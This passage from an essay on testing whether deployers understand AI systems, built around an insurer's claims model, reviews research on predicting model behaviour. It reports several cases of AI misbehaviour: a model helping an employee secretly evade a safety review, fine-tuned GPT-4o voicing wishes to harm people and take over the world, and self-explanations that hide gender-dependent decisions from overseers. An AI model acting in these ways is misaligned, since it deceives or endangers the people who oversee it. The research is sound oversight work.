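The threshold question is the easiest to mark because the insurer already has the scores. If 120 claims a week score between 70 and 79, and handlers found 18 of them complicated, the answers are 120 and 18. The person taking the test should see the weekly totals for each band of scores, since nobody would choose a threshold without them. To mark the questions about the prompt and the weather records, the assessor can run a trial on the test copy and have handlers judge any claims that change queue.

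A change of base model is harder to test, because the insurer may not be able to try the new model before the provider releases it. The assessor can use a past change instead. Suppose the insurer moved to a new model last March and the share of claims on the fast track rose from 52 to 61 per cent. If March was also a mild month with little storm damage, simpler claims may have contributed to the rise. Running the same old claims through both models would isolate the effect of the new model, provided the old one is still available. Staff who were there during the change may remember what happened, so the question is better suited to employees who joined after it.

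Some questions about structure can't be answered, especially those about what happens inside the model. The assessor has to leave them out of the score, even if they are important.

### Appropriateness questions

These are mainly for the managers who decide what to use the system for:

- Could the insurer also use the scores to detect fraud, by sending the lowest-scoring claims to its investigators?
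- What if the insurer replaced the model with a simple rule that puts every claim under €500 with a photo on the fast track?
- What if the main aim became helping people who cannot live in their homes, rather than paying everyone promptly? Would the present way of sorting claims still be suitable?

Trials can answer only part of these questions. The insurer could test the simple rule on last year's claims. If the rule agreed with the handlers on 84 per cent of claims and the model agreed with them on 88 per cent, the rule would sort about 40 more claims a week into the wrong queue than the model. Whether the model is worth keeping then depends on what it costs, how serious those mistakes are and how much the insurer values a rule it can explain to customers.

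For the rest, the assessor needs expert judgement and a *rubric*, a list of the points that a good answer should make. For the fraud question, the rubric could give a mark for each of these:

- The score measures how simple a claim looks, and a fraudster has every reason to make a claim look simple.
- Many low-scoring claims are honest but complicated, so investigators would delay payment to people with serious damage.
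- The insurer could check the idea against past claims in which it confirmed fraud, although it would miss any fraud that nobody had caught.

The experts should write the rubric before anyone takes the test, and two people should mark each answer independently. If the experts disagree about whether a use is appropriate, the markers should score the reasons and not the verdict. The manager who bought the system should not write the rubric, because he may be reluctant to accept replacing it with a simple rule as a good answer.

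People who are not used to writing essays may do better with ShadowBox Lite, an exercise described in *Measures for explainable AI*. A person reads an explanation, lists what is right and wrong with it, and then compares the list with an expert's. The insurer could instead give managers a one-page proposal to use the scores to detect fraud, and count how many of the experts' objections each manager found. This is quicker to mark than an essay, but seeing a proposal on paper may prompt objections that the manager would not have thought of in a meeting.

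### Finding the questions

Chemical plants have long used what-if questions to examine the plant rather than the staff. In a *what-if analysis*, a team of engineers and operators works through a process and asks what would happen if, say, a cooling pump stopped or somebody opened the wrong valve. For each question, the team records the likely consequences, the existing safeguards and any further action it recommends. The US federal rule on process safety management accepts this as one method of analysing hazards. It requires the team to include an employee with experience of that process and the company to update the analysis at least every five years.

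Members of such a team pool their knowledge, and nobody scores their answers. If the operator is wrong about the pump, an engineer may correct him, which improves the analysis. A test, however, has to measure what each person knows without that help. An insurer could still hold a similar session to collect questions, since handlers, engineers and managers will each think of things the others would miss. The assessor could then run trials to find out which of the team's answers were right. People who attended the session will have heard the answers discussed, so they should not be tested on the same questions.

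Questions can also make people think more carefully about a single decision. *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) proposes ten types of question for people about to act on a computer's recommendation, such as a doctor choosing a treatment. Some are close to what-if questions. If a system treats patients aged 50 and over differently, a question about that threshold could lead the doctor of a 48-year-old to think again. Another might be whether the patient could stop smoking before an operation to improve its chance of success. Other types cover missing information, the doctor's own assumptions, the patient's preferences and the consequences of the decision.

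These questions are meant to slow the doctor down, so they need no answer key, and a good one may lead only to another question. Fischer and colleagues have not yet tested whether the questions improve decisions, and so far have only informal feedback from doctors and researchers. The insurer can best use the list to check for gaps. An assessor who had written questions only about forms, prompts and thresholds might notice that she had asked nothing about the customers.

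Fischer and colleagues also advise against having language models write the questions, because the questions could be irrelevant or unreliable. The researchers found it hard to write examples for schools themselves without knowing much about the use, the data or how the system worked. An assessor from outside the insurer would have the same difficulty and need help from its staff.

### Scoring the answers

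The percentage of correct answers can be misleading, because people can get many answers right without understanding the system. If most changes make little difference, someone who always answers "about the same" will do well. A better score measures how far a person gets beyond such a *baseline*:

*S* = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A person who matches the baseline gets 0, one who answers everything correctly gets 1, and one who does worse than the baseline gets a negative score. The baseline could be the result of giving the same answer every time. It would be better to also give the test to a few claims handlers from another insurer, who don't know this system, and use their average if it is higher than that. Otherwise people would get credit for general knowledge of insurance.

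Suppose the test has 30 questions, ten of each kind, and the baseline is 60 per cent. An overseer answers 22 questions correctly and gets half a mark on another, so she has 22.5 marks, or 75 per cent. Her score is (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375, which puts her a little over a third of the way from the baseline to full marks.

However, thirty questions are only a small sample of those the assessor could have asked. The usual formula for a 95 per cent interval is accuracy plus or minus 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the accuracy and *n* the number of questions. Here it gives 75 per cent plus or minus 15.5 points, or from about 60 to 90 per cent. The lower end is the baseline, so *S* could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.76. Someone with a 60 per cent chance of getting each question right would do as well as this overseer, getting 22 or more out of 30, about 9 per cent of the time.

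Adding questions narrows the interval only slowly. With 120 questions and the same accuracy, it would still run from about 67 to 83 per cent, and the assessor would need four times as many answers for her key. Lowering the baseline takes less work. If "rise", "fall" and "about the same" are each correct a third of the time, someone who always gives the same answer scores only 33 per cent. An accuracy of 75 per cent then gives *S* = 0.625, with a range from about 0.39 to 0.86, which is clearly better than guessing. However, staff who practise on such a test may come to expect every small change to have an effect. The assessor should tell them that she chose the questions to balance the answers and that real changes may have an effect less often.

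Marking each prediction as either right or wrong also loses information. If the share of claims on the fast track rises by 7 points, someone who predicted a rise of 10 knows more than someone who predicted a fall. Part marks for near misses would reflect this, provided the assessor decides beforehand what counts as near.

### Confidence and reasons

An overseer does not need to know every answer if she knows when to ask for help, so the test could also measure how well she judges her own certainty. *Measures for explainable AI* recommends that people give a confidence rating with each prediction and explain in their own words why they made it. The insurer could ask for confidence as a percentage and score it with the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. In its simplest form, each answer gets a penalty of (*c* − *o*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and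 *o* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A person who is 90 per cent sure gets a penalty of 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong. People get the lowest penalty on average by stating how sure they really are.

Suppose that two overseers each get 75 per cent of the answers right. One says she is 75 per cent sure every time, and her average penalty is about 0.19. The other always says she is 95 per cent sure, and her average is about 0.23. Answering "50 per cent" every time would give 0.25, so the second overseer's stated confidence is only slightly more informative than that. The assessor should report this penalty separately from *S*, because admitting uncertainty does not make up for not knowing the system. She should also examine every wrong answer given with at least 90 per cent confidence, because the overseer would probably have acted on it without asking anyone.

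Written reasons can reveal when a right answer rests on a wrong understanding of the system. They are slow to mark, so the insurer might ask for them on only a third of the questions, without saying in advance which ones. *Measures for explainable AI* also advises using more than one method, because people who do well on one may do badly on another. In one study it cites, people who drew better diagrams of a system were not better at predicting what it would do. In another, people controlled a simulated industrial process well although their understanding of it was limited and even incorrect.

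It suggests examining 10 to 12 people in depth to see whether the quality of their understanding matches their performance. If it does, later studies can measure performance alone. The insurer could similarly interview a dozen staff and give them a simulated shift that includes some badly sorted claims. If high scorers on the what-if test do not catch more of these claims than low scorers, the insurer should change the test before using the scores to decide who may oversee the system.

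### Who takes the test, and what their scores mean

Everyone who can override, alter or expand the system should take at least part of the test. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) similarly uses separate interview questions for people in different roles. Most of them concern how an organisation does things, but leaders also have to say what would cause them to shut the system down, which is nearly a what-if question. At the insurer, the handlers would get mostly performance questions, the engineers who edit the prompt mostly structure questions, and the head of claims mostly appropriateness questions. Each should also get a few of the others, since people tend to take on parts of each other's jobs. The test should include whoever covers for them at night and on holiday, because a flood could happen while the senior handler is away.

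Some combinations of scores are easy to interpret. A handler who does well on performance but badly on structure can safely review claims but should not approve a new prompt alone. An engineer with the opposite result may improve the system's average accuracy without noticing that she has made it worse for flood victims. A manager who does well only on appropriateness knows what the system is for but needs to work with someone who knows when it stops working. If nobody at the insurer does well on appropriateness, the company may run the system competently but keep it for years longer than it should.

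Someone who does well on structure and appropriateness but badly on performance is more puzzling. She seems to know what the system is made of and what it is for, but not what to do when it goes wrong. Terfloth and colleagues suggest, to explain their board game experiment, that people can gain comprehension by learning about either structure or purpose alone, but need to connect the two to act. If so, she needs practice with real claims that link the two, rather than another course on either. But they came up with this interpretation after seeing their results, and the effect was fragile.

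These profiles are also much less certain than the overall score. With ten questions of each kind, the 95 per cent interval is about 49 to 94 per cent for someone who gets eight right and about 24 to 76 per cent for someone who gets five right. These intervals overlap so much that an insurer should use such a difference only as a reason to talk to the person. The structure questions may also be harder, so it is better to compare each result with other people's results on the same questions than with the person's other results. Testing more staff gives a better picture of the team, but it does not make up for badly chosen questions, because everyone answers the same ten.

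Fischer and colleagues deliberately avoid asking operators to assess how well a system performs, because this would unfairly shift responsibility to them from developers and regulators. A what-if test could do the same. If the handlers cannot say what the system does when the policy database fails, that may be because the provider never told anyone. The insurer should therefore look for questions that most handlers got wrong before it looks at individual scores, since training the handlers will not fix a gap in the manual.

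### Coaching

Once a test affects people's jobs, some will memorise the answers instead of learning how the system works. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had this problem with its written tests for pilots. From the mid-1980s it published all the questions, and by 2004 the test for a private pilot's licence consisted of 60 questions from a bank of 915. Applicants took 73 minutes on average, but at least one finished in two minutes. One flight-planning question took applicants over nine minutes on average, but the fastest answered it in six seconds.

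Casner, Jones and colleagues (2004), in *FAA Pilot Knowledge Tests*, checked whether such applicants understood the material anyway. They gave 48 student pilots who had just taken the official test a mixture of published and altered questions. Shuffling the answers or rewording the questions made no difference. But when the researchers changed only the data in calculation and chart-reading problems, the average score fell from 87.9 to 73.8 per cent. On questions about facts and concepts, the pilots got 87.5 per cent of the published questions right, but only 64.6 per cent of new questions about the same concepts.

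Three flight instructors had agreed that the new questions were no harder than the old ones, but Casner and colleagues concede that they may have been harder. Some pilots may also not have bothered to work through unfamiliar problems after a long exam. Even so, the results suggest that an assessor who only rewords last year's questions will not find out who has memorised the answers. The FAA stopped publishing the full bank's question numbers and began shuffling the answers in 2003. After what appeared to be further changes to the questions, an association of flight instructors said that failure rates on some tests had risen significantly within about a month (General Aviation News, 2011).

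The insurer should keep its questions and trial results secret, and publish only a few examples so that people know what to expect. Writing new questions each year need not take much work, because the assessor can repeat a trial with different claims from the archive. For example, a shorter claim form may put more burst-pipe claims on the fast track but fewer theft claims, so a handler who has only memorised the answer "rise" will get the question about thefts wrong.

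## Can people predict how an AI system behaves when conditions change?

To answer the insurer's performance questions, a handler has to predict what the system will do with a claim unlike the ones she has seen. Researchers have given similar tasks to several hundred people and many AI models, mostly to find out whether explanations of AI decisions are useful. They measure *counterfactual simulatability*, which is how well a person who has seen a model's output, with or without an explanation, predicts its output on a changed input. The people were mostly students and paid online participants, and the researchers did not recruit them for experience in running AI systems, so their results are only a rough guide to how a deployer's staff would do.

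### How the test works

The idea goes back to a 2017 paper by the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, who proposed testing people's understanding of a model by having them simulate it. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) describe two such tasks: predicting the output for a given input, and finding a change to the input that would produce a different output.

Yanda Chen and colleagues adapted the idea to language models in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). A person reads a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and infers how the model would answer a related question. Suppose a model's explanation is that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. A reader would expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even if the answer about starfish is correct.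 Chen and colleagues want explanations to be *precise*, meaning that the inferences people draw from them are right, and *general*, meaning that people can draw inferences about many different questions.

A person may predict well without reading the explanation, so later researchers often run the test twice. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the two phases. In the first, the predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and the changed question. In the second, the predictor also sees the explanation. The explanation is useful to the extent that it makes the predictions more accurate.

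Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used an item that went like this:

1. The researchers asked GPT-4 whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. It answered no.
2. They changed the question by supposing that somebody had altered the Oscars to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins.
3. A participant saw both questions and the first answer, predicted yes or no, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and gave a reason.
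4. The participant then saw GPT-4's explanation as well and predicted again.
5. The researchers compared both predictions with GPT-4's actual answer to the changed question.

The participant had to predict what GPT-4 would say, whether or not it was true, and the explanation left this unclear. GPT-4 wrote that pins have specific dimensions and weights, which suggests that the altered Oscars would work as pins. But it also wrote that Oscars are awards and that bowling would probably damage them, which suggests that they wouldn't.

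### What people can predict

Hong and Roth took 50 yes/no questions from StrategyQA, a collection of questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, that require some unstated reasoning. They made seven altered versions of each. Language models wrote three of these freely, and the other four followed set recipes. The participants were 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models often.

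| How the question changed | Example | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different premise | If France had a president instead of a king, would he visit Berlin? | 36% | 40% |
| Different quantity | "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?" | 82% | 84% |
| Added facts | A question about a pet now mentions that it is a large wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
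| Different key term | "Car" becomes "sports car" | 76% | 80% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | | 58% | 58% |
| All questions | | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The human results hardly support Hong and Roth's conclusion that explanations help people predict the model. Accuracy rose by two percentage points, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Participants were also seeing the same questions for the second time, which may have helped them a little. Meanwhile, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Giving overseers explanations like these might therefore make them much more confident but barely more accurate.

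Even the 61 per cent is less impressive given how often the answer stayed the same. Across Hong and Roth's full set of questions, the answer changed in about 46 per cent of cases, so someone who always repeated the first answer would have been right about 54 per cent of the time. If the 50 questions were typical of that set, people with explanations closed only about a fifth of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score.

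The participants' written reasons help show when explanations are useful. People did well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. One had read that programmes such as the National School Lunch Program provide free or cheaper lunches to students who qualify, and used this to answer a follow-up about how many students are guaranteed lunch. People struggled when the new question changed a condition the explanation did not discuss. Sometimes a plausible detail led them away from a correct first guess. One person saw an explanation compare mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

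People had to predict the answers of GPT-4, a 2023 model that is now several generations old. Newer models get more factual questions right, so people who know the facts could probably predict more of their answers. That would raise prediction scores without anyone understanding the models better.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues studied much simpler models and gave people a chance to learn. They trained two small neural networks on six attributes each, one to sort wines by quality and the other to sort mushrooms into edible and poisonous. The explanations were weights (how much each attribute counts), rules (a small decision tree), or a mixture of the two. The 340 participants each made 40 predictions, with feedback after every one, and then tried 40 times to reverse the model's decision by changing a single attribute.

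People who had the rules in front of them predicted the mushroom model's output correctly 78.7 per cent of the time, compared with 63.9 per cent when they had to remember the rules. For the wine model, the figures were 74.8 and 63.9 per cent. Weights were easier to remember, and people did about equally well whether or not they could see them. But weights were less useful for mushrooms, where people who could see them were right 65.6 per cent of the time. Guessing would have given 50 per cent. No single form of explanation was best, so a deployer would have to test different forms on its own system.

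Reversing a decision was harder. On the wine data, people succeeded in 43.6 per cent of attempts with weights and 26.8 per cent with rules. Part of the reason is that the explanations were simplified copies of the neural networks. Bin Rawshan and colleagues chose cases so that the copy agreed with the network 90 per cent of the time, but the two could still switch from "bad" to "good" at different values of an attribute. A change just large enough to reverse the copy's decision might therefore not have reversed the network's. A loan officer using such an explanation to tell a rejected applicant how much more income she needs could make the same mistake.

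These participants were also a selected group, because the researchers excluded 300 others who failed a short comprehension check. A bank introducing such explanations could not screen out half its staff in the same way.

In the experiments so far, the researchers chose the cases. A deployer with a test copy can choose its own, and people might be expected to learn more that way. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, tested something close to this at a laboratory in Karlsruhe. They gave 64 students of technical subjects half an hour with a model that sorted artificial data into two classes. The attributes were labelled only with letters, so participants couldn't rely on outside knowledge. For any of ten cases, they could ask for small changes that would reverse the model's decision. One group could choose which attributes the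 program was more likely to change. The program set these preferences at random for a second group and kept them fixed for a third.

Afterwards, participants said which attributes mattered, predicted the class of new cases, and picked the change most likely to reverse a decision. The three groups' average scores were between 7.4 and 7.7 out of 10, with no significant difference between them. The group with full control had explored about twice as much as the group with fixed settings and was more frustrated. Although these two groups scored about the same, people with fixed settings rated their own understanding at 4.27 out of 7 on average, while people with full control rated theirs at 3.05. Kölmel and colleagues compare this to the illusion of explanatory depth.

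All three groups had explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations helped. It does suggest that giving overseers a test copy and an afternoon to try it is not enough. They may also need someone to suggest which cases to try.

### Predicting text

An insurer's chatbot writes paragraphs that nobody could predict word for word. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, therefore split each explanation into separate points and checked how many held for a new case. If a model's explanation is that its news summaries include the main event and relevant quotations, a reader would expect both in its summary of a different article that contains them.

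Student annotators found that GPT-4 Turbo's news summaries contained about 80 to 90 per cent of the expected points, but its medical suggestions contained only 50 to 60 per cent. Medical advice can change a great deal with one extra fact. Limpijankit and colleagues give the example of a person who has chest pain during exercise. The model's advice might be to warm up for longer, but if the person mentions a new supplement with a lot of caffeine, the advice might be to stop taking it.

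The annotators checked finished outputs instead of predicting them, so these percentages measure how well the explanations matched the model's behaviour, not how well people predicted it. The medical results are also less reliable, because the language model that split up the explanations did so correctly for 57 per cent of the medical ones, compared with 96 per cent for news. The difference still matters to anyone who runs a chatbot, because staff can probably learn its habits of style and structure from a few examples, but not what it will advise in a case with new facts.

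### What AI models can predict

Most of the recent experiments use AI models rather than people to make the predictions, because models are cheaper. The results help show whether a deployer could use an AI assistant to predict what its system would do, but they don't directly show whether the deployer's staff would know.

Hong and Roth also gave their questions to two AI judges. Explanations raised the accuracy of the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by about 31 percentage points on average, and the accuracy of the stronger judge, GPT-4.1, by about 15. The stronger judge gained less because it already predicted fairly well without explanations.

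These gains are not comparable with the much smaller two-point gain for people, because the judges could answer that they were unable to guess, which counted as wrong, while people had to choose yes or no. On one set of questions, explanations raised the weaker judge's overall accuracy from 48 to 81 per cent, mostly because it answered more of them. It attempted 57 per cent of the questions without explanations and 91 per cent with them, while its accuracy on those it attempted rose only from 84 to 88 per cent.

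The judges also tended to repeat the model's first answer. Explanations reduced this tendency, especially when the first answer was wrong. In those cases, GPT-4's explanations reduced repetition by 20 to 30 percentage points on questions that language models had written, but by at most 15 points on questions made by recipe. Hong and Roth did not report this measure for people, though many participants wrote that they expected the model to be consistent.

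AI judges are a poor substitute for people in this kind of test, because they made the same yes/no prediction as the human participants only about 60 per cent of the time. An insurer could not try out a test on an AI model and assume that human handlers would find the same questions hard.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) used more recent models and more realistic cases in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models to make decisions about records from seven datasets, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to resign. Five other models then predicted what the first model would decide about a similar record, with and without its explanation. The study used 7,000 pairs of records.

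Their measure has the same form as the insurer's score *S*, with accuracy without the explanation as the baseline. Explanations from all 18 models closed between 11 and 37 per cent of the gap between the baseline and perfect prediction, raising accuracy by about 4 to 11 percentage points. The share closed varied by subject, from 6 per cent for moral dilemmas to 43 per cent for diabetes.

Most of this benefit did not depend on the model explaining itself. Mayne and colleagues also tried explanations by a model from a different family that had given the same answer, and these closed only 2 to 4 percentage points less of the gap. The researchers take the remaining difference as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves, which may be right. For a deployer, the more useful finding is that most of the benefit comes from a sensible account of why *any* model might reach a decision.

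Some explanations misled the predictors. In about 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue, giving as its reason a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. In an online summary of the work, Mayne and colleagues point out that an observer would draw the same kind of inference from a hiring model's claim to ignore gender. An overseer who relied on that claim might never check whether the model did ignore gender.

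Even a perfect explanation would not make every answer predictable, because a model can respond differently to the same input on different runs. For the model Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues estimated that knowing its most likely answer to every question would close only 78 per cent of the gap.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, searched for prompt changes that affect a model's behaviour instead of choosing them in advance. Working with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, they built a pipeline called CHIVE. It runs a model 30 times on each of many prompts, most of them from real conversations. Another model looks for odd behaviour in the responses, then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause.

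The model Gemma 3 was wrong in 26 of 30 attempts to describe a short piece of code that produces random numbers. It said a particular call would return values from 2 to 9, when the right answer was 2 to 11. When CHIVE renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which doesn't change what the code does, the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. The old names had apparently suggested a range. In another case, CHIVE traced a model's willingness to help an employee secretly evade a safety review to a line in its standing instructions that told it to be direct, honest and bold. An insurer could easily include such a line without foreseeing this effect.

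Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether AI predictors could tell which edits would change a behaviour. Some predictors saw only the conversation, while others could also use tools that describe the model's internal activity in words or as a list of features. None of the three tools improved the predictions of any of the three leading models tested as predictors. The tools' output often included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other.

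Karvonen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because most of the behaviours were simple and the tools may do better on complicated ones. They had more success training two models to predict how edits would affect the models' own behaviour. Both got substantially better at it, including on kinds of prompt they had not practised on. A provider might one day offer a model that can answer some of a deployer's what-if questions about itself. But the researchers note that anyone with access to a model can make the edit and see what happens. A full CHIVE investigation costs about one or two dollars, so a deployer could afford to build an answer key with the same method.

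### How the choice of questions changes the score

How well people predicted GPT-4's answers depended on how Hong and Roth had altered the questions. Without explanations, the same 28 people were right 82 per cent of the time when a quantity changed and 36 per cent of the time when a premise changed. An assessor who tested only changes in quantity would conclude that people understood GPT-4 well, and would miss that they did worse than a coin toss when a premise changed. Each figure describes only one kind of change, so it is better to report them separately than to average them.

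Mayne and colleagues describe three ways a badly chosen change can spoil a test. Changing only one thing will miss effects that depend on several things together. A random change may produce a case that makes no sense. A change that goes too far from the original requires the person predicting the model's answer to know facts that have little to do with the model's reasoning. Their example of this last problem comes from Chen and colleagues. A model's explanation of why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea compares their weights, and the follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, a person has to know what the model has learned about the weight of a dollar bill.

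People and AI models can also predict a system's output well by solving the problem themselves. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had AI models predict the output of programs that sort texts into categories, such as biographies by profession. The program had misclassified half of the test cases, so a predictor that always gave the correct category would score 50 per cent. On several datasets, predictors given only the category names scored over 70 per cent, apparently because they made many of the same mistakes as the program. Explanations of the program usually changed their predictions very little. Two explanations of how the program recognised dentists, one based on teeth and dentistry and the other on professors and scholarship, led to the same average score.

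Poché and colleagues then tried hiding the names of the categories, as earlier researchers had done to prevent this shortcut. Predictors did best with a dummy explanation that revealed the names but nothing about how the program worked. An explanation can therefore score highly because it gives away the answer.

An experienced claims handler could take the same shortcut as these predictors. If the insurer's system agrees with experienced handlers on 88 per cent of claims, a handler could predict where it will put a claim by deciding where she would put it herself. She would be right about 88 per cent of the time without knowing anything about the system. If half of the questions concerned claims on which the system and the handlers disagree, she would be right only 50 per cent of the time. Poché and colleagues similarly recommend including extra cases that the model gets wrong, which are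 also the cases an overseer most needs to anticipate.

An assessor should also include cases without a neat explanation. Karvonen and colleagues removed unstable behaviour from their main test, such as a story whose heroine changed from Sarah to Anna after a trivial edit, because they did not expect anyone to predict it. That is fair when comparing tools, but a deployer has to deal with unstable behaviour, so its staff should know which of the system's outputs are likely to change for no apparent reason. To test this, the assessor could include a few questions where the correct answer is that nobody can predict what the system will do.

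### New populations, faulty inputs and users who adapt

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers changed one case slightly and kept everything else the same. Deployers more often worry about changes that affect many cases at once or last for months.

Suppose the insurer starts to cover rented flats. The new claims will differ from the old ones in the type of damage, the cost, the person who writes the claim and whether a landlord is involved. A handler may know what each difference does on its own but not what they do together. Mayne and colleagues' records come closer to this than most because they are real and can differ in two respects, but that is still fewer than the four here. The insurer also needs to know about the group as a whole. If 60 claims in every 1,000 move onto the fast track and 60 move off it, the fast-track share stays the same although 120 customers get different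 treatment. A handler could predict the share perfectly and be wrong about all 120 customers. A test for a new population therefore needs questions about both single claims and the total.

Small changes match faulty inputs better, because a fault often affects one field. If the claim form starts to record every missing date as 1 January 1900, an assessor can make the same change to old claims to see the effect. But researchers usually avoid such cases. Mayne and colleagues chose real records partly because an earlier method had produced breast cancer patients whose details were medically inconsistent. That makes sense for judging explanations, but a broken data feed produces inconsistent records too. The closest evidence from people is probably Hong and Roth's questions with a changed premise. People did worst on these questions, and the explanation often did not cover the new condition.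 An explanation of how the system handled a normal claim is similarly unlikely to mention what it would do with a claim whose date was recorded as 1900.

An AI system's behaviour is hardest to predict when its users adapt, because the inputs then depend on what people have seen the system do. Keyon Vafa and colleagues studied part of this process in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They collected data on how people judge whether a model will answer a question correctly after seeing it answer another. These judgements were predictable but often did not match what the models could do. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could perform worse on the tasks people chose to give them.

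This could happen if people avoid a weak model after seeing it fail but trust a strong one with too many tasks. If the insurer's chatbot explains a complicated exclusion correctly, a customer may assume that it can also add up the value of her stolen belongings. The new chatbot may be better than the old one at both tasks and still cause more errors, because customers never trusted the old one with the sums. The models in this research are old, and newer ones may fail in fewer or different places. The data also covered only what people infer from a single answer, whereas regular customers see many.

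Customers may also learn to influence the system. If word spreads that claims mentioning only one damaged room are paid quickly, more people will describe their damage that way. A handler could correctly predict how the system would score each of these claims but not foresee that customers would start to write them. To foresee that, she needs to know how customers behave as well as how the system does. Rerunning last year's claims would not reveal the change, because those customers did not know which claims were paid quickly. The insurer could run a small trial with real customers, but they may take months to work out what gets a claim paid, and a short trial would be over by then.

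## Can anyone say what a change inside an opaque model would do?

A structure question keeps the claims the same and changes the system. The insurer's staff can find some answers by changing a threshold or editing a prompt on a test copy. They would find it much harder to say what would happen if the provider retrained the model on different data, and often the people who built the model don't know either.

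### Do developers understand their own models?

De Jong and De Haro write in the *Synthese* paper that successful design "always demonstrates technological understanding", because nobody can produce and control a phenomenon without knowing enough about what causes it. In their view, a designer must be able to work out how a change in the structure *X* would change the phenomenon *P*.

Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, looks like a counterexample. Developers have built models that write software and hold conversations, but they cannot work out from a model's weights what it will do. If someone altered a thousand of those weights, the developers would have to run the model to find out how its behavior had changed. Companies have also made other useful products without understanding how they work. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane didn't discover how it relieves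 pain until 1971.

One reply is that developers understand the training process, even if they don't understand the model it produces. They choose the training data, the network's architecture and the measure of success, and they know a good deal about how these choices affect the result. A baker can likewise know what more yeast does to a loaf without knowing any biochemistry. On this view, developers design the training process rather than the model. These choices are the structure of that process, and the trained model is the phenomenon it produces.

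What-if questions about the recipe can test this reply. Developers can answer some of them very well. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes how the company predicted the model's final training error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Developers can also usually count on a model to learn the skill its training data demonstrate. They are much worse at predicting what else it will learn from the same data.

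The reply therefore supports only part of the claim. Developers do understand how to make a model that scores well on a chosen measure, but a deployer also needs to know about behaviour that nobody measured. De Jong and De Haro could answer that understanding comes in degrees, so anyone who builds a working model must have some. That is true, but it makes the claim much weaker. A developer who trains fifty models and keeps the best one succeeds partly through selection, and needs less foresight than someone who builds a good model on the first attempt.

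Deep learning shows that a design can succeed even when the designer cannot reason from the structure to the result. A bank or an insurer therefore cannot assume that a provider who can build a good model can also say what a change to it would do.

### Three reasons for not knowing

In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: companies keep their systems secret, many people lack the training to read code, and some systems are too complex for anyone to follow. These explain why a person cannot see how a system works, but an assessor also needs to know whether anyone has the answer to a particular question.

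Sometimes a deployer can't answer a what-if question only because it lacks access to the provider's data or results. Suppose an assessor asks the insurer's engineers how the scores would change if the provider removed all flood claims from the training data. The provider may have tried this and not shared the results. The engineers can't repeat the experiment without the data, but the insurer could ask for the results or require them in the contract.

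In other cases nobody knows. The provider may never have trained a model without flood claims, and it cannot tell from its existing model's weights how such a model would behave. It could find out by training one, if the answer were worth the cost.

Training can also leave the answer unsettled. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google called this problem *underspecification*. Training usually starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order, so two runs of the same recipe produce different models. The researchers trained groups of models that differed only in such details. The models in a group did about equally well on ordinary test data, but their performance could differ noticeably in new conditions, such as on eye scans from a type of camera missing from the training data.

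If the insurer's provider retrained the claims model with the same recipe, the new model might therefore treat floods differently from the old one, even if its overall accuracy were the same. Training one more model would show only what that model does. Before retraining, anyone could at best predict a range of possible results.

### Side effects of training data

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues reported an unexpected result of *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security holes. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also said, in reply to questions unrelated to code, that it would harm people and wanted to take over the world. They used the name *emergent misalignment* for this effect, in which fine-tuning on a narrow flaw makes a model behave badly in general.

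How often this happened depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 20 per cent on eight questions Betley and colleagues selected afterwards for their interesting answers, but 6 per cent on 48 questions they had chosen in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models twice each, using the same recipe but different random seeds. Only two of the 12 became significantly more misaligned in both runs, and three others did so in just one. This looks like underspecification, though the runs may differ less than the significance results suggest. For one version of Llama, misalignment rose by 0.99 points on a ten-point scale in one run, which was not significant, and by 2.06 in the other, which was.

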